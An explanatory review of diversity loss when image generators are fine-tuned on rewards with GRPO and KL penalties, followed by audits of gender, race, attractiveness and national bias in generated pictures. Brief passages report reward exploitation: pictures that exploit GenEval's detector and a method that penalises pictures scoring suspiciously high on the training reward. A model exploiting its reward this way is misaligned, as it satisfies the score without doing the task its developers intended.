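Developers often train a finished image generator further so that its pictures get a higher score, called a reward. The reward can be a text–image score, a prediction of which picture people would prefer, or the result of a rule, such as an object detector's check that a picture shows three cups. This training makes pictures follow prompts better, but it also usually makes the pictures for any one prompt more alike.

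### Comparing pictures in a group

Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that researchers first used on language models. For each prompt, the program repeats four steps:

1. Generate a group of pictures with a sampler that adds some fresh noise at every step.
2. Calculate the reward of each finished picture.
3. Convert each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group.
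4. Adjust the model so that the denoising steps behind pictures with a positive advantage become more likely, and those behind the others less likely.

The formula for the third step is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has one round cookie with a reward of 1.0 and three other cookies with 0.9. The round cookie's advantage is 1.73 and the others' is −0.58. Rewards of 0.901 and 0.900 would give the same advantages, because they are divided by the group's standard deviation, so training can amplify meaningless differences. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text with and without this division. The model's diversity, measured by the average distance between pictures in a neural network's features, fell from 21.84 to 18.15 with the division and to 19.37 without it.

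### Why one picture can take everything

GRPO tries to raise the expected reward. If p(x) is the probability of picture x and r(x) its reward, this is:

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x)

The average reward is linear in the probabilities. Suppose round cookies have a reward of 1.0, and stars and squares have 0.9. The learned shares of 70% round cookies, 20% stars and 10% squares give an average reward of 0.97, while drawing only round cookies gives 1.0. Moving one percentage point from stars to round cookies adds 0.001, however few stars are left. Putting all the probability on the best picture is therefore always optimal, though if several pictures tie for best, any mixture of them is equally good. Spreading probability over several pictures can be the only optimum if the objective has another term that depends on the distribution itself, such as its entropy.

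Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make this argument about language models. They stress that it holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because people may not want a model to produce only the single best text.

Two analyses describe how the shares change on the way there, and they differ about ties. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, use a growth equation from evolutionary theory, where wₖ is the share of one kind of picture:

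rate of change of wₖ = wₖ × (average reward of kind k − average reward overall)

Under this rule, stars stay twice as common as squares while both disappear. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, instead study a simple model that adjusts one number per outcome by gradient ascent. In this model, the more common of two equally good outcomes extends its lead over the other as long as some worse outcome remains. They say collapse does not require unequal rewards, but if every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages in their equation are zero, so the probabilities don't change.

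### A penalty for leaving the original model

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, whose distribution is p_ref:

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β D(p‖p_ref)

D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and combining the two sums gives:

J(p) = −β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / (p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

If Z is the sum of p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all pictures, dividing by Z turns the bottom of the fraction into a proper distribution:

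p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective is then −β D(p‖p*) + β log Z. The second term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when p equals p*. So p* is the optimum. For the cookies, it gives:

| β | Round (reward 1.0) | Star (0.9) | Square (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| 0.1 | 86.4% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
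| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a β of 0.001 is common. At that strength, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equally probable outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Perfect optimisation will then leave almost no variety in the outputs.

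If all three cookies had the same reward, their shares would stay at 70%, 20% and 10% for any β above zero. The penalty can preserve these proportions, but it never makes a rare output more common than an equally good one. To become as common as round cookies at β = 0.1, squares would need a reward higher by 0.1 × ln 7, or about 0.19. GX-Chen and colleagues turned this into a method that adds the required amount to the reward of every output above a quality threshold. They tested it on language models and models that generate molecules.

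The formula also connects reward training with guidance. If the reward is an ideal text–image score, log [p(x|t) / p(x)] plus a constant, then p* is the guidance-tilted density with strength γ = 1 + 1/β. A real score only approximates this, but training would build into the model the tilt that guidance otherwise applies at each sampling step.

Stopping training early can have a similar effect to the penalty. Under the growth equation, the shares after training for time s are proportional to p_ref(x) exp(s r(x)), which is the penalised optimum for β = 1/s.

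### Shrinking variety and rare pictures

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the collapse during training. They mapped the generated pictures with DreamSim, a model that measures how similar two pictures look to people, and drew contours around the areas where pictures were concentrated. These areas shrank steadily as GRPO training continued. The Dirac delta in the title is a distribution with all its probability at a single point, which is the limit of p* as β approaches zero if one picture has the highest reward.

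They also identify a second cause: how the program searches for the optimum. GRPO learns only from pictures that the current model generates. Suppose training has pushed squares down to 0.1% of pictures, although the optimum for β = 0.1 would keep 4.5%. The penalty should bring them back, but it can act on squares only when the model generates one. About 98% of groups of 24 pictures, the size He and colleagues used, would contain no squares. Recovery is possible in principle but could take far longer than anyone trains.

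One response is to keep earlier pictures in a buffer, as Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) do in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. The model can then learn again from high-reward examples that it now seldom generates.

Liu, Li and colleagues' own method, DRIFT, keeps generating fresh pictures but changes the training in three places:

- **Sampling.** The program generates twice as many pictures as it needs and keeps a closely clustered half. This removes outliers whose rewards would otherwise dominate the update.
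- **Prompting.** It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, with more noise at the early denoising steps, when the overall composition takes shape.
- **Reward.** It gives each picture a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the others in its group. A cap on the bonus keeps badly distorted pictures from earning too much.

The sampling step gave 8.56% to 30.77% more diversity at the same reward, depending on the measure. This was compared with the opposite strategy, which keeps the pictures with the most widely spread rewards, so the gain over ordinary sampling could be smaller. Prompt noise gave 2.86% to 15.38% more diversity when added during training, but made no noticeable difference when added only while generating the final pictures.

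### Does the diversity bonus leave the optimum unchanged?

Liu, Li and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based reward shaping, which is supposed to help a program learn without changing what it should learn. Suppose a designer rewards a robot in a maze for every step toward the exit. The robot might earn more by walking back and forth than by leaving. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each position a value, called its potential Φ, and rewarding only changes in it:

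bonus for a step = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is a discount factor, usually 1 or slightly less, and is unrelated to guidance strength. An agent that steps forward and then back loses the bonus it gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses of this form don't change which strategy is best.

With γ = 1, the bonuses along a whole path add up to Φ(final state) − Φ(first state), because the terms in between cancel. If the task ends, Φ(final state) can still depend on what the program did. Müller and Kudenko (2025) therefore say that the potential must be zero in every state where the task can end. Liu, Li and colleagues cite their paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, for the shaping technique.

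DRIFT does not meet this condition. Its potential is the picture's diversity, which it takes to be zero for the starting noise, so the total bonus is just an ordinary diversity bonus on the finished picture (times a constant if γ is below 1). If the final potential were zero, as the guarantee requires, every picture would get the same total bonus of zero and GRPO would learn nothing from it. The paper's proof does not treat the final state separately.

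A calculation with the cookies shows that the optimum does move. Let the distance between two cookies be 1 if their shapes differ and 0 if they match. A cookie's expected bonus is then λ × (1 − the share of its own shape), where λ is the weight of the bonus. Without a KL penalty, the shares settle when every shape has the same total reward. For λ = 0.3, this happens at 56% round, 22% star and 22% square:

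round: 1.0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 1.13

star or square: 0.9 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 1.13

Without the bonus, the optimum was 100% round cookies. At a weight of 0.1 or less, the bonus is too small to make up for the difference in reward, so the optimum is still 100% round. The bonus also doesn't restore the learned shares, since stars and squares end up equally common.

The claim that the optimum is unchanged is therefore wrong for DRIFT, and the bonus can preserve variety only because it changes the optimum. The bonus depends on the other pictures in the group, which makes the expected reward nonlinear in the distribution. In DRIFT's own tests, the main reward rose more slowly when λ was very large, which fits this account.

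### What DRIFT gained

Liu, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium on two preference scores, PickScore and HPSv2, and generated 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts. They report 3.88% to 81.42% more diversity than other reinforcement learning methods at matched reward, and 14.38% to 56.45% more reward at matched diversity. Each figure is an average over the competing methods, and the ranges cover four measures of diversity, two generators and two rewards.

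The table shows some of the results for PickScore. Recall is how much of the original model's range the pictures still cover.

| Method | DreamSim diversity, SD 1.5 | DreamSim diversity, SD 3.5 | Recall, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| GARDO | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
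| DRIFT | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The 81.42% gain is in recall, shown in the last column, where all the methods score very low. DRIFT recovered about half of the DreamSim diversity that GRPO had lost in the older model and a third in the newer one, but only about a tenth of the lost recall. The training bonus was also based on DreamSim, so the other measures are better independent checks. DRIFT's lead on them was usually smaller, and with HPSv2 as the reward, DiverseGRPO beat DRIFT on one measure for the older model.

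### Rewarding rare groups

DiverseGRPO sorts the pictures for a prompt into clusters by their DreamSim distances and gives each picture a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures and n is the size of its cluster. With 16 pictures, this factor is 2 for a picture in a cluster of four and 1.15 for one in a cluster of 12. In one run, a side view of an elephant appeared late in training, and the bonus helped the model keep producing such views.

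Liu, Huang and colleagues also changed when the penalty applies. They found that the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity, which fits Jin and colleagues' finding that early guidance affects layout. The ordinary KL penalty is weakest at these steps because its formula divides by the amount of random noise the sampler adds. DiverseGRPO drops this division for the first four steps and removes the penalty from the later ones.

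At similar quality, DiverseGRPO's pictures were 13.9% to 18.8% more varied than GRPO's, as measured by DreamSim. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran GRPO without the KL penalty because the penalty slowed learning too much for a fair comparison. DRIFT's tests included the penalty, and DiverseGRPO still had higher DreamSim diversity than GRPO.

Diversity rewards can also apply within one picture. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DisCo, which compares all the faces in a picture of several people and penalises those that look too similar.

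### When the penalty blocks learning

A strong KL penalty preserves variety by keeping the model close to the original. This is a problem if the original model rarely does what the developer wants. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with a penalty weight of β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01 and 28% without a penalty.

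GARDO applies the penalty only to suspicious pictures, which are about 10% of each batch. A picture is suspicious if it ranks much higher on the training reward than on two other scores. GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one from time to time, and multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. Bad pictures have negative advantages, so they get no bonus for being unusual, whereas DRIFT and DiverseGRPO add their bonuses to the reward or advantage of any picture. A generator trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time.

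He and colleagues also trained the model on GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. HPSv3 is a preference score that they did not train on:

| Method | GenEval | Diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 15.6 | 6.73 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 21.73 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the distance factor | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
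| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary penalty preserved nearly all the diversity but removed almost half of the improvement on GenEval. That run also left out the division by the standard deviation, but this made little difference here. GARDO kept the whole improvement and produced more varied pictures than the original model.

The distance factor matters because replacing the reference model makes the penalty less effective at preserving the original shares. If training reached the optimum each time, every replacement would multiply the shares by exp(r/β) again. Five rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same result as one round at β = 0.02, with 99.7% of the cookies round.

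### How much comes from a flawed score

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, argue that biased scores are a primary cause of the collapse. One version of HPSv2 gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures that people rate lower, so training on its scores makes all the generator's pictures glossy. Adding "realistic" to the prompt before scoring a glossy picture lowers its score. They built on this by learning a general correction to the score and training the generator on the corrected version. They report better results for both variety and human preference.

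However, the 3,200 prompts in their benchmark name specific styles, layouts, tones and features of people, so it measures whether a model can still draw what the prompt asks for. A generator could do well on it and still draw a round cookie every time the prompt is "a cookie".

In theory, the score sets the pictures' ranking and the gaps between them, and the objective determines how strongly those gaps affect the output. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the rise from 70% to 86% round cookies comes entirely from a reward difference of 0.1. If round cookies are no better than the others, that difference is a flaw in the score, and text–image scores tend to favour typical examples. Reducing the difference to 0.001 would leave 70.2% round cookies. Without a penalty, even a difference of 0.001 makes a batch of only round cookies the sole optimum. A more accurate score therefore helps most when the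 objective also has a term that protects variety.

The experiments suggest that the objective and the training method account for a substantial part of the lost diversity. GenEval's rules ignore style, yet GRPO without a penalty still reduced diversity by 29%. Part of that drop could come from pictures that exploit the detector, since many had blurred backgrounds and visible artefacts. DRIFT matched the other methods' preference scores while recovering a third to a half of the lost DreamSim diversity. None of these papers measures the effect of the objective and training method separately from that of the reward. Doing so would take a training run in which every correct picture gets the same reward, so that any remaining loss of diversity among correct pictures could not come from the reward.

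## Pictures of workers and social groups

The same narrowing that leaves out star-shaped and square cookies when the prompt is "a cookie" may leave out women, or people who aren't white, when the prompt is "an engineer." Researchers have been counting how often different groups of people appear in generated pictures since 2022, when text-to-image programs became widely available. They disagree about how much of the skew the generators add and how much was already in the training pictures.

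### Traits and jobs in an early model

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of ten prompts that did not mention gender, race or nationality, such as "A photo of the face of a poor person". The pictures of a poor person and a thug showed dark skin, and those of a terrorist showed brown men with dark hair and beards. The pictures of attractive people showed features such as pale skin, blue eyes or long, straight hair. Bianchi and colleagues described these features but did not count how many pictures had them.

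The researchers counted the people in generated pictures of ten occupations by gender and race. They used CLIP to turn portraits of people who had stated their own gender and race into vectors, averaged the vectors for each group, and assigned each generated picture to the group with the closest average. By this method, every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was a woman, and 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States.

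The results for cooks and chefs show that the model did more than exaggerate workforce shares. In the US figures, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but in the pictures most chefs were white and most cooks were not. Exaggerating the real shares would not have reversed the order, so the reversal must have another source. Bianchi and colleagues point to the association between whiteness and prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. The labelling could also have contributed, because CLIP's vectors represent clothing and background as well as faces.

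Asking for the opposite of a stereotype often failed. Most pictures of "a white poor person" still showed people with dark skin, sometimes with blue eyes, and many of "a white terrorist" showed the same long beards. Adding "from diverse cultures" made pictures of software developers and flight attendants more varied but made little difference for terrorists. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", OpenAI's generator DALL-E showed the visibly disabled person listening to someone else. This problem disappeared when "blonde" replaced "disabled".

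Bianchi and colleagues chose these examples because they were striking, and report no failure rates. The failures resemble the trouble that Teotia and colleagues' models had with beds without pillows. Both generators date from 2022, so these results are weak evidence about what current generators can draw on request.

### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification means that a skew is larger in the outputs than in some comparison set. Bianchi and colleagues compared their pictures with the US workforce. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term only for shifts away from the training data. The same pictures can therefore show amplification under one definition but not the other.

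Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own training pictures from LAION. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A portrait photo of an attorney". CLIP labelled the gender of each person, and the researchers kept only pictures with a single face and a confident label. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then:

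amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Comparing the outputs with training pictures whose captions named the occupation gave an average amplification of 12.57 percentage points. But unlike the prompts, more than half of these captions (59.5%) stated the person's gender, and more often when it was unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones, another case of reporting bias. The captions also used "president" for leaders of companies and sports bodies, while the generator mostly drew heads of state.

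Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts:

| Training captions | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompts | Four standard prompts | 6.76 |
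| Most similar and without gender words | Four standard prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The last row partly reflects captions that state the gender, which the generator followed 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, the figure in that row was 2.05.

Their figures for engineers show that how biased a generator appears depends on what its pictures are compared with. The generator drew women 10% of the time. Women appear in 40% of the training pictures of engineers whose captions state a gender, 10% of those whose captions don't, and 25% overall, which implies that about half the captions state it. In the US, 16% of engineers are women, according to the labour statistics used in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026).

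| Comparison set | Women in the set | Women in the outputs | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 16% | 10% | 40 − 34 = 6 |
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | 10% | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Training pictures without gender words in the caption | 10% | 10% | 40 − 40 = 0 |

All three rows are correct. The last one suggests that the model accurately learned what people leave unsaid when they write "engineer". This points developers to the captions. If no caption had stated a gender, the model would have learned what "engineer" means from all 1,000 pictures, 25% of which show women, but it would have had less practice drawing "a female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people actually use.

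The captions make no difference to someone who types "an engineer" and gets men in nine out of ten pictures. A finding of zero amplification is about the cause of the skew, and the skew is the same size in every row.

Some amplification remained after the adjustments, especially for the prompt that asked for "a portrait photo", where it was still 8.72 points. Guidance could account for part of this, since it can favour the more common kind of picture, but Seshadri and colleagues did not vary it. They also excluded occupations whose skew changed direction between the training pictures and the outputs. Their formula would understate the change in these occupations. If 74% of teachers in the comparison set were women and 17% in the outputs, the formula would give an amplification of only 9 points, although the share of women had fallen by 57 points.

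### Open models and the male default

That drop is a real result. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, half of which they classed as historically male and half as historically female. With five gender-neutral prompts and 20 pictures per prompt, they had 100 pictures for each occupation and version, or 8,000 in all. They subtracted the US workforce share of women from the share in the pictures, so a negative gap means too few women:

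| Version | Men in the pictures | Average gap, all 20 occupations | Average gap, historically female occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | −41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | −39.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | −45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | −26.0 points |

The table covers older open models, released between 2022 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models most people use now. It does show that a newer version can be more skewed than the one before it. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved unevenly. It drew far more female teachers and social workers than its predecessors, but 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier models.

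The last column is hard to explain as an exaggeration of workforce patterns. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion XL. A generator that exaggerated the real shares would draw almost no male hair stylists. Gupta and Brown's results look more like a general tendency to draw men, which each job's stereotype strengthens or partly offsets.

Gupta and Brown's results also conflict with Bianchi and colleagues' count. All of the nurses in the earlier study's pictures were women, whereas 35% to 42% of those in Gupta and Brown's were men. The two studies used different prompts, model versions and labelling methods. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, with a setting that makes it return a label even if it cannot find a face. Some of their prompts asked for a person "at work", whose face might be small or hidden. One of the two researchers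 checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48.

Errors on that scale cannot explain the overall result. If the pictures were half men and half women, DeepFace would have had to label more than half of the women as men to reach the measured average of 76.4% men. The finding that men are a majority (57.6%) in historically female occupations is less secure. If the true share of men were 45%, mislabelling 23% of the women as men would be enough to produce it.

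A much larger study, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), found a similar tendency with more careful labelling. The researchers gave five open models (Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and four newer ones) 3,217 prompts about "a person" (or "someone", "a friend" and so on) doing everyday activities, in everyday places, with common objects or at work. They cropped each picture to the person before labelling gender, so that a background such as a kitchen or garage would not influence the label. After removing pictures with no identifiable person or with both men and women, they had 2.29 million pictures.

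The models generated more men than women overall, especially when the prompt named only a place. The pictures of activities followed familiar gender stereotypes. Women appeared in about 88% of the pictures of baby care and 76% of those showing grocery shopping, but in only 8% of those showing car maintenance and 3% of those showing mowing. Only 9% of the people playing computer games were women, although research that Girrbach and colleagues cite finds that the image of gamers as mostly male is more stereotype than fact.

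The choice of country also affects the comparison. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared pictures from five models, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, with German employment figures and found no increase in gender skew. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 drew a larger share of women than in the German figures. However, the study compared whole sectors, which can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a sector has two equally large occupations, one with 80% women and one with 20%. A generator that drew only women for the first and only men for the second would still match the sector's average of 50%.

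### Commercial generators

Audits of commercial generators have also found gender skew in pictures of occupations. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) examined more than 750 pictures from DALL-E 3 and Ideogram and found that both reinforced traditional gender stereotypes, to different degrees. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, although women are 47.1% of employed people in the United States. US statistics give the share of women for eight of those 11 occupations, and it is above 47.1% in seven. Always drawing an occupation's majority gender could contribute to such a result, even if the generator had learned accurate shares.

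For newer systems, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, audited Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 as they were in January 2026. He used four prompts that name no occupation and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each system. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men:

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
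|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Pooling the two systems' results would give 61.5% women, which looks fairly balanced but matches neither system. The open models' male default is therefore not universal. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew in its training data, but he had no access to either company's methods. Both systems defaulted to white people. DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people as white, and none of those in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black.

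These prompts provide little evidence about occupations. Gupta and Brown made a small comparison with the earlier GPT-image-1, using 20 of its pictures for each of five jobs. Men made up 16 of its 20 programmers (80%), compared with 97% to 100% for the Stable Diffusion versions, but all 20 of its construction workers were men. With so few pictures, small differences may be due to chance.

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested a broader range of systems, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, for a different default, attractiveness, in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. They used 27 generators to make 51,300 faces from prompts that combined eight occupations with gender and with racial or national labels but never mentioned attractiveness. When 550 US adults rated the attractiveness of a sample from 1 to 7, photographs of real people averaged 3.10. All 23 generators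 with enough rated pictures scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points.

Faces generated from prompts for white people also received higher automated attractiveness scores than faces from prompts for Black people, in every generator and on both main measures. The scores may be biased towards white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also scored real photographs. The gap there was 0.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for the generated faces. A constant bias in the scores therefore can't explain the whole gap. But the scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.48 and 0.61), so the size of the racial gap is less certain than the overall increase in attractiveness.

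### Editing a face to fit a label

A picture of an engineer can be compared with real engineers, but there is no such reference for words like "gay" or "straight", which describe nothing that a face can show. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, a study accepted for the language-technology conference EMNLP 2026, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave GPT Image 1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 1,002 AI-generated faces to edit. They asked the models to make each person look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian and also "gay" or "straight", which gave eight requests per face.

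Gemini carried out more than 99% of the requests. GPT refused 17% to 30% of them even after five attempts, depending on the collection the face came from. It refused more often for "gay" than for "straight", and sometimes accepted a request it had just refused. When Datta and colleagues instead showed the models 150 of the faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight, both consistently declined, typically explaining that appearance does not reveal sexual orientation.

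To test whether the two groups of edited pictures differed systematically, the researchers trained image classifiers to tell them apart. If they did not, the classifiers would be right about half the time, as they were when separating two random halves of the same group. A second experiment replaced sexual orientation with having or not having a criminal record, and both models carried out more than 97% of those requests.

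| Pictures the classifier had to separate | Accuracy, Gemini | Accuracy, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the "straight" pictures | 50–52% | 51% |
| Two halves of the "gay" pictures | 50–53% | 50–52% |
| "Straight" and "gay" | 83–84% | 87–88% |
| Without and with "a criminal record" | 71–77% | 86–87% |

The figures for criminal records are less precise because they varied by about 12 points between runs. Accuracy alone also does not show which features the classifiers used, and a brighter background could have been one of them. Datta and colleagues report that the results held when they controlled for background, zoom and facial expression. In a separate analysis, skin and hair contributed most to the classification. Hair made up about 49% of the total contribution in female-presenting faces and 22% to 27% in male-presenting ones, though long hair also fills more of the picture.

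Leaving the face unchanged would have been correct, since any face can belong to a gay or a straight person. But the request calls for a visible difference, and a model can draw only on social associations to produce one. Under Bordalo and colleagues' ratio, it would use features that are more common in pictures labelled "gay" than in other pictures, however rare they are among gay people. Captions probably make this worse, because people seldom mention sexual orientation unless it is relevant to the picture. Neither idea is tested directly here, and KhudaBukhsh acknowledges in *AI models alter faces to give people stereotypical ‘gay,’ ‘straight’ or ‘criminal’ features* that it is unclear where the models' visual stereotypes come from.

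The wording of the instruction also pushed the models toward altering faces. In a pilot, the models had sometimes indicated orientation without changing how the person looked, by adding another person, often as an apparent partner, or symbols such as rainbow flags. Datta and colleagues then prohibited extra people, flags and symbols to study appearance. Their results therefore show what the models do when faces, hair and clothes are the main things left to change. Users who don't add these restrictions may get more flags and fewer altered faces.

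The edits also affected later text. Datta and colleagues gave both models the edited pictures, without saying how they had made them, and asked for a short character sketch of each person. Across more than 28,000 sketches, jobs in fashion and theatre were more common for the "gay" pictures, and sports such as soccer were more common for the "straight" ones. The models would not name a person's orientation from a face, but their sketches still differed by label, and only the pictures could have conveyed that label.

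### Judging identity from a picture

In all of these audits, a person or program decides what kind of person each picture shows. A generated person has no gender or race beyond what viewers perceive. Girrbach and colleagues argue that labelling perceived gender is more acceptable for generated images than for photographs, because there is no real person to misidentify. Workforce statistics, however, record how people describe themselves, so comparing them with the audits' labels assumes that appearance matches self-description. That assumption is least reliable for people whose appearance doesn't fit a category.

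Most of the audits allow only two genders, and some remove ambiguous pictures. Seshadri and colleagues dropped any picture for which CLIP's predicted probability was below 90%, and Girrbach and colleagues dropped those in which nobody's gender was clear. These rules make the labels more reliable but would also discard a picture of an androgynous engineer, so the audits can't show how often generators draw such people.

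Racial labels and skin-tone measurements can give different impressions of the same pictures. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures had a skin tone of type III or darker on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, compared with 6% of GPT's. Yet DeepFace labelled nearly everyone from both systems as white, so the two systems would seem almost equally uniform from the racial labels alone. Skin-tone measurements can also be misleading, because lighting and make-up change the colour of the pixels. Balestri corrected for lighting but could not remove the blush that the generators often added to women's faces.

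Small changes in wording can also reverse a result, as "someone" did for GPT Image 1.5. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly women. An audit with one prompt per occupation could therefore find either result for attorneys, depending on the wording. Using several prompts helps only if each has enough pictures. Gupta and Brown report that the share of men varied more between prompts in newer versions, with the average standard deviation rising from 9.6 to 13.3 points. But with 20 pictures per prompt and a true share of 80%, the measured share would have a standard deviation of about 9 points through chance alone, so much of this variation may be noise.

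### Effects on viewers

Counting pictures does not show whether they change what people think. Alvero and colleagues tested one such effect in a hiring experiment in which 570 US adults rated job applicants whose profiles included a photograph. Depending on the group, eight of the profiles had ordinary photographs of real people, retouched versions of the same photographs, or AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found highly attractive. All groups also saw the same 12 real applicants, mixed in with these eight.

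Participants who saw the generated faces would have invited 72.5% of the 12 real applicants to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the applicants 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

The differences are modest, and the experiment involved one job and one session. Alvero and colleagues chose unusually attractive generated faces, rated 5.75 on average compared with 2.99 for the real ones, so ordinary generated faces might have less effect. The two sets also differed in racial composition and polish, so the cause is uncertain.

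The experiment did not vary how the pictures matched gender to occupation, so it cannot show whether seeing ten pictures of engineers, nine of them men, changes anyone's beliefs about engineers. Alvero and colleagues cite earlier research in which gender-biased online images shaped viewers' beliefs. Bianchi and colleagues rely on a longer line of psychological studies linking repeated exposure to stereotyped images with discrimination and hostility. Both give reason to expect harm from skewed generated pictures, but neither measures its size.

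## Countries, cultures and repeated captioning

The prompt "a house" doesn't specify a country, just as "an engineer" doesn't specify a gender. Image generators often produce something that looks American. If users name another country, they may get a few stock symbols of it instead of the range of things found there. Naming a country can therefore reduce the bias toward American images while making stereotyping worse.

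### When the prompt names no country

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries how well generated pictures matched their own surroundings. The pictures came from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and showed ten common things, including a house, a kitchen, a wedding and a flag. Half of the prompts had the form "high definition image of a house". The other half added the participant's country, as in "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". Each person rated 80 pictures from 1 (not at all like their surroundings) to 5 (to a great extent):

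| Participants' country | Country not named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | +0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | +0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | +0.80 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 | +1.24 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | +1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | +1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | +1.10 |

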